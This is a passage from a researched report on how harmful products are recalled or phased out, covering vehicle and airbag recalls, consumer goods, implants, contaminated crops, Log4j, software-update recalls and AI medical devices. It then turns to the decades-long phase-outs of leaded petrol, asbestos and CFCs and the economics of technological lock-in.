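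The problem also affects the other figures. The median delays cover only delays that have ended, so they leave out the longest. The 71% for case reports describes harms that a doctor could recognise in a single patient, since case reports can reveal only those. Liver damage, the most common reason for withdrawal at 18%, may rank first partly because it is easy to notice. Sudden liver failure in a healthy person makes doctors look for a poison. The studies also count suspected reactions, so the list of withdrawn drugs presumably has the opposite error and includes some harmless ones.

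The successes above are therefore weak evidence of how often people catch a harm. Merck's large trials, run for other purposes, revealed rofecoxib's effect on the heart. Doctors in Boston noticed the harm from diethylstilbestrol because the cancer it caused was almost unheard of in young women. If the drug had instead caused ordinary breast cancer at age 60 in one exposed daughter in 1,000, they would have had no cluster to investigate.

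## How much of a recalled product can be got back?

Patients use up drugs, but cars, heaters and cots stay in use for years after production stops, and someone has to find each one to recall it. American carmakers repair about three in five recalled vehicles within about fifteen months. For household goods already in people's homes, the recorded share is closer to one in seventeen. Some products also multiply after release, because they are living plants or cost nothing to copy. Their makers have made the faulty version rare but have seldom eliminated it.

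### From defect to repair

Vehicle recalls in the United States have unusually clear rules and good records. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) supervises them and describes the procedure in its *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). A recall starts when a carmaker or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or does not meet a safety standard. The carmaker then files a report that describes the problem, identifies the affected vehicles and explains how it will fix them for free.

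Identifying the vehicles to recall can be difficult. Factory records connect each car's identification number to the parts inside, but the carmaker still has to know which parts are bad. If airbags are exploding, it needs some idea of the cause, or it will recall the wrong cars, whereas a regulator can withdraw a whole drug because of a pattern of injuries.

The carmaker must write to owners by first-class mail within 60 days of filing its report. If the replacement part isn't ready, it sends an interim warning and a second letter later. Owners then have to take their cars to a dealer. The carmaker reports the number of repairs every quarter for two years and then once a year for three more, and NHTSA calculates the completion rate:

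completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

Vehicles that a dealer inspects and finds sound count as remedied.

Suppose a carmaker recalls a million cars. After five quarters, owners have scrapped 40,000 and exporters have shipped 10,000 abroad, which leaves 950,000. Dealers have repaired 580,000 of those. The completion rate is 580,000 ÷ 950,000, or 61%, and 370,000 cars in the country still have the defect.

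If the defect injures one person a year for every 100,000 cars, the 950,000 cars would have caused 9.5 injuries a year without the recall. The 370,000 unrepaired cars would cause 3.7 if they are no more dangerous than the rest. If they are older and carry twice the average risk, they would cause 7.4, and repairing 61% of the cars would prevent only 22% of the injuries.

The rate can also rise without any repairs. If owners scrap another 100,000 of the unrepaired cars, it becomes 580,000 ÷ 850,000, or 68%. Excluding scrapped cars is reasonable because they can't hurt anyone. But the calculation also excludes exported cars, which are still defective when they reach another country.

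The 61% in this example is the average share of recalled vehicles that the major manufacturers had remedied by the fifth quarter. NHTSA found this by examining 3,297 recalls of cars and light trucks from 2010 to 2022, covering 336 million vehicles. The yearly figure ranged from 52% for recalls begun in 2015 to 69% for those begun in 2022. The carmakers supply these counts, and the agency cannot verify them.

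### Takata

The largest vehicle recall in American history concerns airbag inflators made by Takata, a Japanese supplier. An inflator is a metal canister containing propellant, which burns in a fraction of a second and fills the bag with gas. Takata used ammonium nitrate, which breaks down over years of heat and humidity. Degraded propellant burns too fast and can burst the canister, throwing metal fragments at the people in the car. NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States and counts at least 400 alleged injuries.

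Honda's first recall, in 2008, covered only about 4,000 cars, because Takata blamed manufacturing mistakes in particular batches. More inflators burst, and more small recalls followed, each based on a similar explanation. NHTSA concluded only in 2016, from independent investigations, that age, moisture and temperature swings could make any of these inflators without a drying agent dangerous. The American recalls eventually covered about 67 million airbags. Knowing the mechanism mattered much more here than it did for withdrawing thalidomide, because the wrong explanation left millions of dangerous cars out of the early recalls.

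Takata's competitors could not make tens of millions of replacements at once. By October 2015, dealers had fixed 22.5% of the 23.4 million airbags then under recall. NHTSA sorted the cars into twelve groups by age and climate and gave carmakers a deadline for having parts ready for each group. The deadlines ran from March 2016 for the most dangerous group to September 2020 for the last.

Some carmakers meanwhile fitted new Takata inflators of the same design. This lowered the risk, since a new inflator takes years to degrade, but the cars' owners had to come back for a second repair. WHDH's *Takata recall of 10M inflators could be last of air bag saga* describes the recall of these stopgaps, which Takata estimated at 10 million, although many had never gone into a car.

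NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021) reports that carmakers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of the 67 million inflators by January 2021. In July 2026, Consumer Reports cited an analysis by the vehicle-history company Carfax that estimated about 5 million repairs were still outstanding. Part of the decline came from scrapping, which removes about 4.5% of the American fleet each year. At that rate, scrapping alone would take about 15 years to halve the number of unrepaired cars, though probably less because these cars are old.

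Official progress figures need careful reading because, since 2022, carmakers have been able to ask NHTSA to list separately the owners who never reply or who refuse the repair. The agency can then see where further letters are pointless, but the recalled airbags are still in those owners' cars.

Carmakers can raise repair rates a lot by persisting. Ford told the owners of certain 2006 Ranger pickups not to drive them, and it offered towing and loan cars. NHTSA reported that the repair rate for these trucks rose from 6% in January 2018 to 82% that October, and that the rate for the most dangerous Hondas, model years 2001 to 2003, reached 96%. Mercedes-Benz, however, had repaired only 12.2% of its cars by the fifth quarter of its Takata recalls, compared with 70.2% in its other recalls. A low rate in a carmaker's early reports may therefore reflect a shortage of parts or effort, which money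 can fix, as well as owners who cannot be found.

In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled another 1.6 million vehicles, this time with Takata inflators that do contain a drying agent. Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026) reports that none of these inflators had burst. Eighteen years of experience with the fault had enabled testing groups to find early signs of degradation and model how it would progress, so the carmakers could act before anyone was hurt.

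### Old, cheap and second-hand

In NHTSA's statistical model, the best predictors of a recall's completion rate are the age of the oldest vehicle in the recall, the manufacturer, and how long owners wait for a remedy. Owners get about 80% of vehicles repaired when they hear within 60 days that the repair is ready, and about 50% when they wait more than a year. Presumably, some owners forget and others lose patience after a dealer turns them away.

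Recalls reach a smaller share of older cars, mainly because dealers and manufacturers lose touch with the owners. A new car returns to the dealer for servicing under warranty, and the dealer can do the recall work on the same visit. Later, the owner goes to a cheaper garage or sells the car, and the manufacturer may have no address for the next owner. In recalls begun in 2022, the completion rate was about 85% when the oldest vehicles were from model year 2023 and around 40% when they were from 2015.

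Eric Green, the trustee of a fund that compensates people injured by Takata airbags, wants the states to close this gap. EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026) describes letters he sent on 1 December 2026, asking officials to require the repair before an owner can renew a car's registration, pass an inspection or transfer ownership. The idea is promising because owners who ignore recall letters still have to register their cars. But it would depend on having the parts, and the burden would fall on people with old cars, who may find it hardest to spare a day for the repair.

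Most household goods have no register. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees them, analysed 865 cases closed in the fiscal years 2013 to 2016. Its *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts 2018* (2018) reports that companies had corrected 65% of all recalled units, but only about 6% of those that consumers already had. The overall rate is higher because it includes goods still in warehouses and shops. For example, a recall would have an overall rate of 65% if two-thirds of the units were still unsold and the company corrected 95% of those and 6% of the rest.

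| Recalled products | Share remedied |
|---|---|
| Vehicles, when the oldest in the recall is at most three years old | 84% |
| Vehicles, all ages | 61% |
| Consumer goods, when the company contacts buyers directly | about 50% |
| Consumer goods priced at $10,000 or more | about 32% |
| Consumer goods announced by press release | 6% |
| Consumer goods priced under $20 | 4% |

*The figures for consumer goods cover only units that had reached consumers.*

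Owners have less to gain from returning a cheap product, and few will post back a $10 toy for a refund when they can put it in the bin. But price affects the response less than whether the company contacts owners directly or relies on a press release, which is something companies can change. Two recalls of emergency transmitters, which people wear to call for help, did very well because the companies knew who their customers were, about 200,000 people, and the customers could see why a dead transmitter mattered. Williams (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, made better direct notice the commission's first priority for its work with companies.

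The 6% figure is probably too low as a measure of safety. Charles Samuels, a lawyer at the CPSC workshop, objected that the commission divides by the number of units distributed rather than the number still in use. People throw recalled goods away, mend them or stop using them without telling anyone. If owners had already thrown out half the units, the rate among those still in use would be about 12%, which is still poor. Other errors raise the figure. The commission counts a repair when a customer asks for the kit, even if the customer never fits it. Nancy Cowles of Kids in Danger, a charity, suggested that the recalls with the worst response were likely to be still open and so missing from the data.

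Some later evidence is a little better. WHIO, an Ohio broadcaster, reported a finding by Kids in Danger that owners and companies had returned, repaired or destroyed 22% of the children's products recalled in 2022. But the records are patchy. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that only 61% of firms had submitted their monthly progress reports more than three-quarters of the time. In three of the 865 cases, somebody died after the commission announced the recall.

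### Implants

Doctors generally know where an implant is, but leaving it there may still be the right decision. In October 2007 the American company Medtronic stopped selling Sprint Fidelis leads, thin wires that run through a vein and connect an implanted defibrillator to the heart. Some of the wires had fractured. A broken lead can fail to deliver a shock that the patient needs, or deliver a series of painful shocks for no reason. About 268,000 people worldwide had received one.

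Some 2.3% of the leads failed within 30 months, compared with 0.9% of an older Medtronic model. The defect was serious, but most patients still had a working lead. Scar tissue grows around a lead, and pulling it out can tear the vein or the heart. Medtronic and the FDA therefore advised doctors not to remove leads that still worked. By 2009 Medtronic had identified 13 deaths possibly connected with the lead, and four of those patients had died when doctors tried to remove it.

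Doctors monitored the patients instead. Medtronic also wrote software that doctors could load into implanted defibrillators to detect early electrical signs of a fracture and sound an alarm. When a lead did fail, surgeons often threaded a new one alongside and left the old one in place. The recall ended new use and reached most of the patients, but relatively few leads were removed because removal was more dangerous than the defect for many people.

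### Seeds and software that spread

It can be harder to work out how much of a product needs recalling when the product is a crop rather than a car. The company Aventis engineered StarLink maize to make an insecticidal protein. The US Environmental Protection Agency licensed it in 1998 for animal feed but not for human food, because the protein was slow to digest and might have caused allergies. In September 2000, campaigners announced that a laboratory had found StarLink in taco shells. Farmers had planted it on less than half a percent of America's maize land, but wind carries maize pollen between fields, and grain elevators mix the harvests of many farms. Food companies recalled more than 300 products.

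Aventis gave up its licence within weeks and, with the Department of Agriculture, bought back grain from farmers. The department also bought contaminated seed from seed companies, and millers and exporters tested huge amounts of maize. Federal regulators stopped recommending the tests in 2008, after more than seven years of removal, because they had concluded that the protein was practically gone from the food supply. The costs included a $110 million settlement with farmers who had never grown StarLink but whose maize had lost value because of it. Government scientists tested the blood of 17 people who thought the maize had made them ill and found no sign of an allergy to the protein, so the recall may not have prevented any illness.

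Bayer and the companies it took over tested LibertyLink rice, which tolerates a weedkiller, in small plots until 2001, then shelved it without ever putting it on sale. In 2006 it turned up in ordinary American long-grain rice, at about six grains in every 10,000. Japan stopped buying American long-grain rice, the European Union demanded tests, and prices fell. Investigators never established how the contamination happened. Growers stopped planting a popular variety whose seed stock was contaminated and tested seed of other varieties before planting. The European Union lifted its emergency rules in 2010, and in 2011 Bayer agreed to pay about $750 million to some 11,000 farmers.

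In November 2006 the American government approved the rice, which made the stray grains legal in the United States without removing any of them. That was reasonable if the rice was safe, as the regulators had concluded, but it didn't help farmers whose foreign customers still refused the rice.

Both crops became rare because people could control the next generation. American maize farmers buy fresh hybrid seed each year from a limited number of companies and breeding stations. Cleaning up the seed stock reduced contamination in the following harvest, even though nobody could separate the contaminated kernels from the rest of the grain in a silo. A cheap and reliable test was just as important. If the plants had been weeds that seeded themselves along roadsides, buying back the harvest would have achieved much less.

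Software spreads by copying. Log4j is a free library, maintained by volunteers, that Java programs use to record events. In December 2021 its developers disclosed a flaw that had been there since 2013. If a program logged a certain kind of text, the library could fetch code from an attacker's computer and run it, so in some systems typing a line into a chat window was enough to take over the server. The developers published a first fix within days and had corrected the remaining problems by the end of the month.

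Nobody had a list of the programs that contained Log4j. Google's researchers found that more than 35,000 Java packages depended on the vulnerable versions, most of them indirectly. A company that had never heard of Log4j might use a billing program built on a database tool that was built on Log4j. Each developer in such a chain may have to update before the next one can. A US government review board reported in 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or more.

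The old versions are also still available. Maven Central, the main public store of Java software, generally keeps everything it has published, because deleting an old version could break every program that needs it. Sonatype, which runs the store, counted about 300 million downloads of Log4j in 2025. About 13% of these, or 40 million, were versions with the 2021 flaw, although a free replacement had been available for four years.

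These figures measure downloads, and automated systems may fetch the same file thousands of times, so there are probably far fewer than 40 million vulnerable programs. Attackers cannot reach all of them. But the downloads show that even new use of the faulty version has not stopped. Stopping new supply is the easy part of most recalls, but it is hard with a file that anyone may copy, as it is with copies of model weights.

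### Recall by software update

When a product stays connected to its maker, the maker can repair it without finding the owner. Tesla's recall of December 2023 covered about two million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there, because the cars' Autopilot system did too little to make drivers pay attention. Tesla sent new software over the internet, so owners did not have to visit a dealer. A remote update largely removes the obstacles that keep completion rates for ordinary recalls near 60%, such as lost addresses, missing parts and owners who do not make the effort.

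An update may not fix the defect even when it is installed. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Tesla's update was adequate, after identifying 20 crashes in cars that had received it. For monitoring purposes, the agency classes all recalls with remote remedies as high-risk, along with recalls of airbags and school buses.

A recall can deliver a fix to every driverless car without solving the problem. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled 3,067 vehicles because they sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo had already installed new software on all of them by mid-November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, kept recording violations. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

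By NHTSA's formula, Waymo's completion rate was 100%. The formula counts vehicles that have received the remedy, whether or not the remedy is sound. A new part of a proven design usually is, but Takata's stopgap inflators were an exception, and updates to driving software may quite often be unsound too. A car has to recognise a stopped bus from many angles, in traffic and in poor light, and engineers can't test every case before sending out an update. They may need to see it on the road to learn whether it has solved the problem. But Waymo could send a second update as easily as the first, whereas a carmaker with a faulty replacement part has to track down the cars again.

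Medical devices that use AI, such as programs that look for tumours in scans, provide a larger sample. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, compared the FDA's list of 950 such devices with its recall database in November 2024. They found that 60 of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these. Seventy-nine recalls (43.4%) came within a year of clearance. That is roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the FDA's usual, quicker route, which does not require a prospective trial in patients.

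Of these recalls, 108 (59.3%) were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years, which suggests that software is not always quick to correct. An open recall does not prove that hospitals are still using faulty devices, because the FDA closes a recall only after the company has documented its work. Some of the 108 had also only just begun. The study left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, so it may have missed the quickest corrections, such as a bug fixed overnight and called routine maintenance.

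A follow-up study gives some support to that suspicion. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices and found recalls for 43, at a median of 458 days after approval. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of the purely software devices. Hardware can break in more ways, which may account for much of the difference. Makers of pure software may also repair their products without announcing a recall.

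The most common problem, reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, concerned use, including people using the software in ways its manufacturer did not expect. A company can send a corrected program to every hospital in a day, but if radiologists are relying on it for scans it wasn't designed to read, somebody has to retrain the radiologists.

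## Why did some widely used technologies take decades to phase out?

Merck ended sales of rofecoxib at once, but the United States took more than 70 years after the first warning to get lead out of petrol for cars, and Britain took a century to ban asbestos. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damaged the ozone layer, were about as widespread, but rich countries stopped making them for most purposes 22 years after scientists first suspected harm. The main obstacle to phasing out CFCs was lack of knowledge, while for lead and asbestos it was the power of producers, which also affected what people found out about them.

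| | Leaded petrol | Asbestos | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use began | 1923 | About 1880 | 1930s, widespread from the 1950s |
| Harm first suspected | 1922 | 1898 | 1974 |
| Harm established | 1970s | 1930 (lung scarring), 1955 (lung cancer), 1964 (mesothelioma) | 1985–1988 |
| Scale at the peak | At least 200,000 tonnes of lead a year from American cars | Over 800,000 tonnes a year imported into the European Union | About a million tonnes a year worldwide |
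| New use ended | United States 1996, last country 2021 | Britain 1999, European Union 2005, continues elsewhere | Rich countries 1996, developing countries 2010 |
| What remains | Lead in soil and sediment | Fibres in older buildings | Gas in the air, old insulation and landfills |

*Harm counts as established here once most independent specialists accepted it, so those dates are approximate.*

### Leaded petrol

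In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to sell more powerful engines, but they knocked because the fuel ignited too early. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at the company, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to the fuel prevented this. The European Environment Agency dates the first warning to 1922, when a chemistry professor, Mansfield Clark, told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked General Motors whether it had considered the danger. Midgley replied that the company had considered it very seriously, although it had no experimental data.

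In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within about a week, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. New York State banned leaded petrol. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil had set up to make the lead additive, suspended sales while a government committee investigated. The committee had seven months and examined 252 people, mostly drivers and garage and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure and wider use might cause chronic disease. It urged the government to keep studying the question, but the Public Health Service never did. For the next 40 years, Ethyl and General Motors funded and conducted all the research on the additive.

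In 1926 the committee didn't know what small doses of lead would do over decades, so lack of knowledge was part of the problem. It lasted so long because the companies selling lead also paid for the science. Their leading expert, Robert Kehoe, found lead in Mexican farmers who lived far from any industry and concluded that a certain amount in the body was natural and harmless. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Collingridge treated lack of information about a technology and lack of power to change it as separate difficulties, but in this case the industry's power prolonged the lack of information.

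Alcohol was an alternative to lead. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting on petrol containing 30% alcohol and praised it as a fuel. Four years later, with money invested in lead, he and his superior said that scientists knew of no other remedy for knock, although about two dozen countries were using alcohol blends. The agency calls alcohol equally effective, which may be too generous. Midgley had put the cost of alcohol from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, while a gallon of petrol needed only a few cubic centimetres of the lead additive. But alcohol also never competed fairly in the market, because Ethyl refused to supply wholesalers who dealt in alcohol blends until it lost an antitrust case in the Supreme Court in 1940. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, estimates that 90% of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

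Leaded petrol finally began to decline because of a different pollution problem, smog. From the 1975 model year, American carmakers fitted catalytic converters to reduce smog, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. New cars therefore needed unleaded petrol, and demand for leaded petrol fell as old cars were scrapped. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium papers, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered cuts in lead on health grounds, partly in case someone invented a converter without platinum. Industry challenged the rules up to the Supreme Court and lost.

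The benefits of phasing out leaded petrol appeared quickly. *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review of the health evidence, describes national surveys in which Americans' blood-lead levels fell from 1976 onwards, closely following the decline in leaded petrol. Other countries were much slower to phase it out, and most developing countries still sold it in 2002. In 2010 Innospec, the last large maker of the lead additive, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to protect its sales. Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars in July 2021, according to the UN Environment Programme. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

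Lead doesn't break down, so the tonnes of it that cars emitted are still in soils and sediments, where children can swallow it as dust. The damage it does to children's brains is mostly permanent.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is a heat-resistant, fibrous mineral that manufacturers used in insulation, brake linings, cement and more than a hundred other products. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos* (2001), trace warnings about its dangers back to Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1906, a French inspector counted about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile mills. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

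In 1930, a British government study established that asbestos causes lung scarring, or asbestosis. It found the disease in 66% of the workers with at least 20 years in the industry. The government introduced dust controls in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought two prosecutions in the next 37 years. The Independent quotes a letter in which one director of Turner & Newall, Britain's largest asbestos company, proposed to another "stretching the regulations for our own ends".

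The cancers came to light later. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving workers at one asbestos factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors had tried to stop him from publishing. In 1960 doctors in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma, a very rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, and traced 45 of them to asbestos. Some of the patients had been exposed only by playing on waste dumps as children.

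Lack of knowledge is a fair excuse for not banning asbestos in 1930, but a poor one for failing to enforce the dust rules. It hardly excuses the 35 years Britain took to ban the last type after 1964, when most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

Some of the delay would have been hard to avoid even if the industry had been honest, because asbestos diseases take between 10 and 40 years to develop and factories gradually became less dusty. When researchers proved that the conditions of 1930 had killed people, manufacturers could reply that conditions had since improved, and nobody could show for another few decades that the newer conditions were also deadly. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". A doctor told a British inquiry in 1906 that conditions had improved, and others were still making the same argument in the 1960s. The argument was weakest for people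 who installed asbestos, because they worked outside the regulated factories and breathed far more dust. An American study in 1964 found asbestosis in 339 of 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years' exposure.

Substitutes for most uses of asbestos existed by the 1970s, and some American oil refineries had used mineral wool in the 1940s. Gee and Greenberg blame the slow change on cartels that held substitutes back, and on an asbestos price that left out the cost of illness and of cleaning up buildings. They cite a study for Greenpeace Netherlands which estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965, rather than 1993, would have prevented about 34,000 of 52,600 expected cases of disease. The estimate depends on what builders would have used instead, but most of those illnesses came from exposure after the main facts about asbestos were known.

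European asbestos imports had already fallen to 100,000 tonnes by 1993, so the bans mostly confirmed a decline. They didn't cover the asbestos already in walls, ceilings and pipes. A London surgeon died of mesothelioma at 47 because, as a student between 1966 and 1973, he had used hospital tunnels with damaged pipe insulation. Building owners often leave undamaged asbestos sealed in place because removing it releases fibres, much as doctors left working Sprint Fidelis leads in patients. Other countries, led by Russia, still mine more than a million tonnes a year.

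### Chlorofluorocarbons

Midgley also developed CFCs as a safe refrigerant. They aren't flammable or toxic, and they barely react with anything, so manufacturers went on to use them in spray cans and foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that this stability made CFCs dangerous, because they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because it comes out of the reaction unchanged.

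Scientists in the 1950s could not have detected the early damage to the ozone layer, so they did not ignore evidence of it. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) estimated when today's satellites would have detected the loss if they had been in orbit from 1950. They ran a climate model 16 times from different starting conditions to separate the effect of the chemicals from natural variation. The satellites would have detected the loss in 1957, in the upper stratosphere over the tropics, when its main cause was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent. But instruments on the ground measured the total amount of ozone overhead, which changed less in the 1950s than it varied naturally.

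After 1974, there was a theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer, but no observed loss. According to Guan and colleagues, the theory prompted many people and some governments to phase out CFCs in spray cans by 1980. CFCs do the same damage whichever product they escape from, but refrigerators kept using them because they were harder to replace there. A deodorant maker could use another propellant or a pump, whereas a refrigerator maker needed a new fluid, new lubricants and a redesigned compressor. Spray cans were also an easy target for consumer boycotts, so entrenchment wasn't the only difference, but the comparison is still about as close as history offers to a test of its effect with knowledge held constant.

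In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was collapsing every spring. The theory had not predicted this collapse and had placed ozone loss much higher in the atmosphere. Chemists later found that reactions on the surface of icy clouds caused the hole. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists were still arguing about the cause. Like the drug regulators, the negotiators acted on a signal before they had a full explanation, though their partial explanation was much better than any that existed for thalidomide.

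The Montreal Protocol at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete phase-out by 1996, with developing countries following by 2010. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), countries have now phased out nearly 99% of the substances the treaty bans.

The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly, because nobody can retrieve escaped gas. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that these chemicals have declined by about a third over Antarctica since their peak around 2000. It projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic. In the meantime, more gas will leak from the old building insulation and landfills mentioned in Axios' *Ozone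 layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025).

Progress is hard to see in any single year. The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because of unusual winds, but NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, reports an estimate that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chemical levels of 2000. Unlike the injuries from lead and asbestos, the ozone hole will eventually close by itself if people stop adding to the damage, although the skin cancers it has already caused will not go away.

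### How entrenchment works

An established technology has an advantage over a new one because its owners have already paid for the equipment. Suppose an old factory costs 6 a tonne to run and cost another 3 a tonne to build, while a safer process would cost 5 a tonne to run and 3 to build. Anyone starting from scratch would choose the safer process, at a total of 8 instead of 9. But the owner of the old factory has already paid to build it, so switching would mean paying 8 a tonne instead of 6. The owner therefore keeps the factory running until it wears out or someone forces it to close.

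Technologies also take longer to phase out when other equipment depends on them. Carmakers designed engines for the octane that lead provided, and some older engines needed the lead to protect their valves. Standards and skills have a similar effect. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it. People who earn a living from a technology also organise to defend it, as Ethyl and the asbestos cartels did.

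The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how such effects can lead a whole market to a poor choice even when every buyer acts sensibly. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, assumed that each technology improves as more people adopt it. People arrive one at a time and choose whichever option pays them more at that moment. In his numerical example, the payoffs are:

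| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 34 |

The first person gets 10 from A and 4 from B, so picks A. This raises A's payoff slightly and leaves B's at 4, so the second person has even more reason to pick A, and everyone afterwards does the same. Nobody adopts B, although it would have been the better technology for anyone with more than 30 predecessors. If the payoffs rise evenly between the columns, 100 people who all choose A get 1,495 between them, compared with the 1,885 they would have got if they had all chosen B.

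The same numbers illustrate Collingridge's power premise by showing how delay makes a switch more expensive. To launch B at the outset, a government would have to pay the first adopter just over 6 and each later one a little less. B would need no more help after 20 adopters, and the total would be about 63. If the government waited until 100 people had chosen A, the next person could get 20 from A, so the payments would start at 16 and continue for 54 people. The total would then be about 435, nearly seven times as much.

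Everyone in this example has the same tastes, so A is bound to win. Another version of the model adds chance: half the people naturally prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the payoffs. A person who prefers A gets *a* + *r·n*<sub>A</sub> from A and *b* + *r·n*<sub>B</sub> from B, where *a* is larger than *b*, *n* is the number of people already using each technology, and *r* is the value each of them adds. This person will still choose B once B's lead in users exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. If the natural preference is worth 5 and each user adds 0.5, B needs a lead of more than 10. Early on, the lead rises and falls at random. Eventually it crosses either this threshold or the corresponding one for people who prefer B, and from then on everybody picks the same technology, so chance among the first few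 dozen buyers can permanently decide which one wins.

One way out is for somebody to own B. In the first example, an owner who foresaw the final payoffs could spend 63 on introductory discounts and earn it back from later customers, who gain far more than that. This requires foresight and some way to keep competitors from taking the reward. Ethyl had patents on its lead additive, but nobody could patent alcohol, so the private sponsor backed lead, the worse option.

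### The QWERTY dispute

Economists disagree about how often markets get stuck with the worse option, and much of the debate has been about the typewriter keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY layout, which dates from the 1870s, had survived through an accident of timing. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David thought the layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s was clearly faster. He cited US Navy experiments in which the gain in speed paid for a typist's retraining within ten days of full-time work.

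In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the records and found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The Navy's 1944 study was poor. It retrained only 14 typists on the Dvorak layout (*The Dvorak Keyboard*) and compared them with a dissimilar QWERTY group. It also measured the Dvorak typists' progress from their speeds on the first and last days of training, but averaged the first four and last four days for the QWERTY typists, which hid part of their improvement. A 1956 government test found QWERTY at least as efficient, and later research found little or no advantage for Dvorak, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*.

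Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case. Anyone can now change the layout in a computer's settings without buying a new machine, and very few people do, which adds some evidence for their view. Defenders of Dvorak rightly answer that relearning to type takes time and effort, but a large gain in speed should tempt at least the people who type all day.

The dispute doesn't affect Arthur's mathematics, since his model shows only that harmful lock-in can happen. But if the most famous example of harmful lock-in is doubtful, it is probably less common in ordinary markets than the model might suggest. Strictly defined, harmful lock-in requires that a better option existed, that people knew about it, and that switching would have gained them more than it cost. When all three conditions hold, someone can usually make money by arranging the switch.

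Even a market that always found the best keyboard would have kept leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs in use, because the people choosing them did not bear most of the harm. A typist with a bad keyboard suffers from it personally, whereas a driver who bought leaded petrol got a smoother engine and exposed other people's children to lead. Asbestos companies likewise left much of the cost of illness to workers, their families and the health service. Increasing returns made these products harder to remove, but intervention was needed because the harm fell on other people.

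### What made phase-outs faster

Every successful phase-out had a substitute, but having one was not enough. Builders went on installing asbestos for decades while mineral wool was on the market. Who would profit from the change mattered more. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, also had the laboratories to develop replacements. In 1986 DuPont said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market, and in 1988 it announced it would stop making CFCs. Asbestos mines, by contrast, had nothing else to sell. Canada, then a major asbestos exporter, challenged France's 1997 ban at the World Trade Organization and lost the final appeal in 2001.

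Having few producers can therefore speed up a phase-out or block it. Agreements are easier to reach and police with fewer producers, but Ethyl's near-monopoly also helped it control the research and keep out alcohol as a rival fuel additive. In its study of late responses to hazards, the European Environment Agency calls asbestos and CFCs technological monopolies and recommends using more than one technology to meet each need. Collingridge likewise advised keeping options open.

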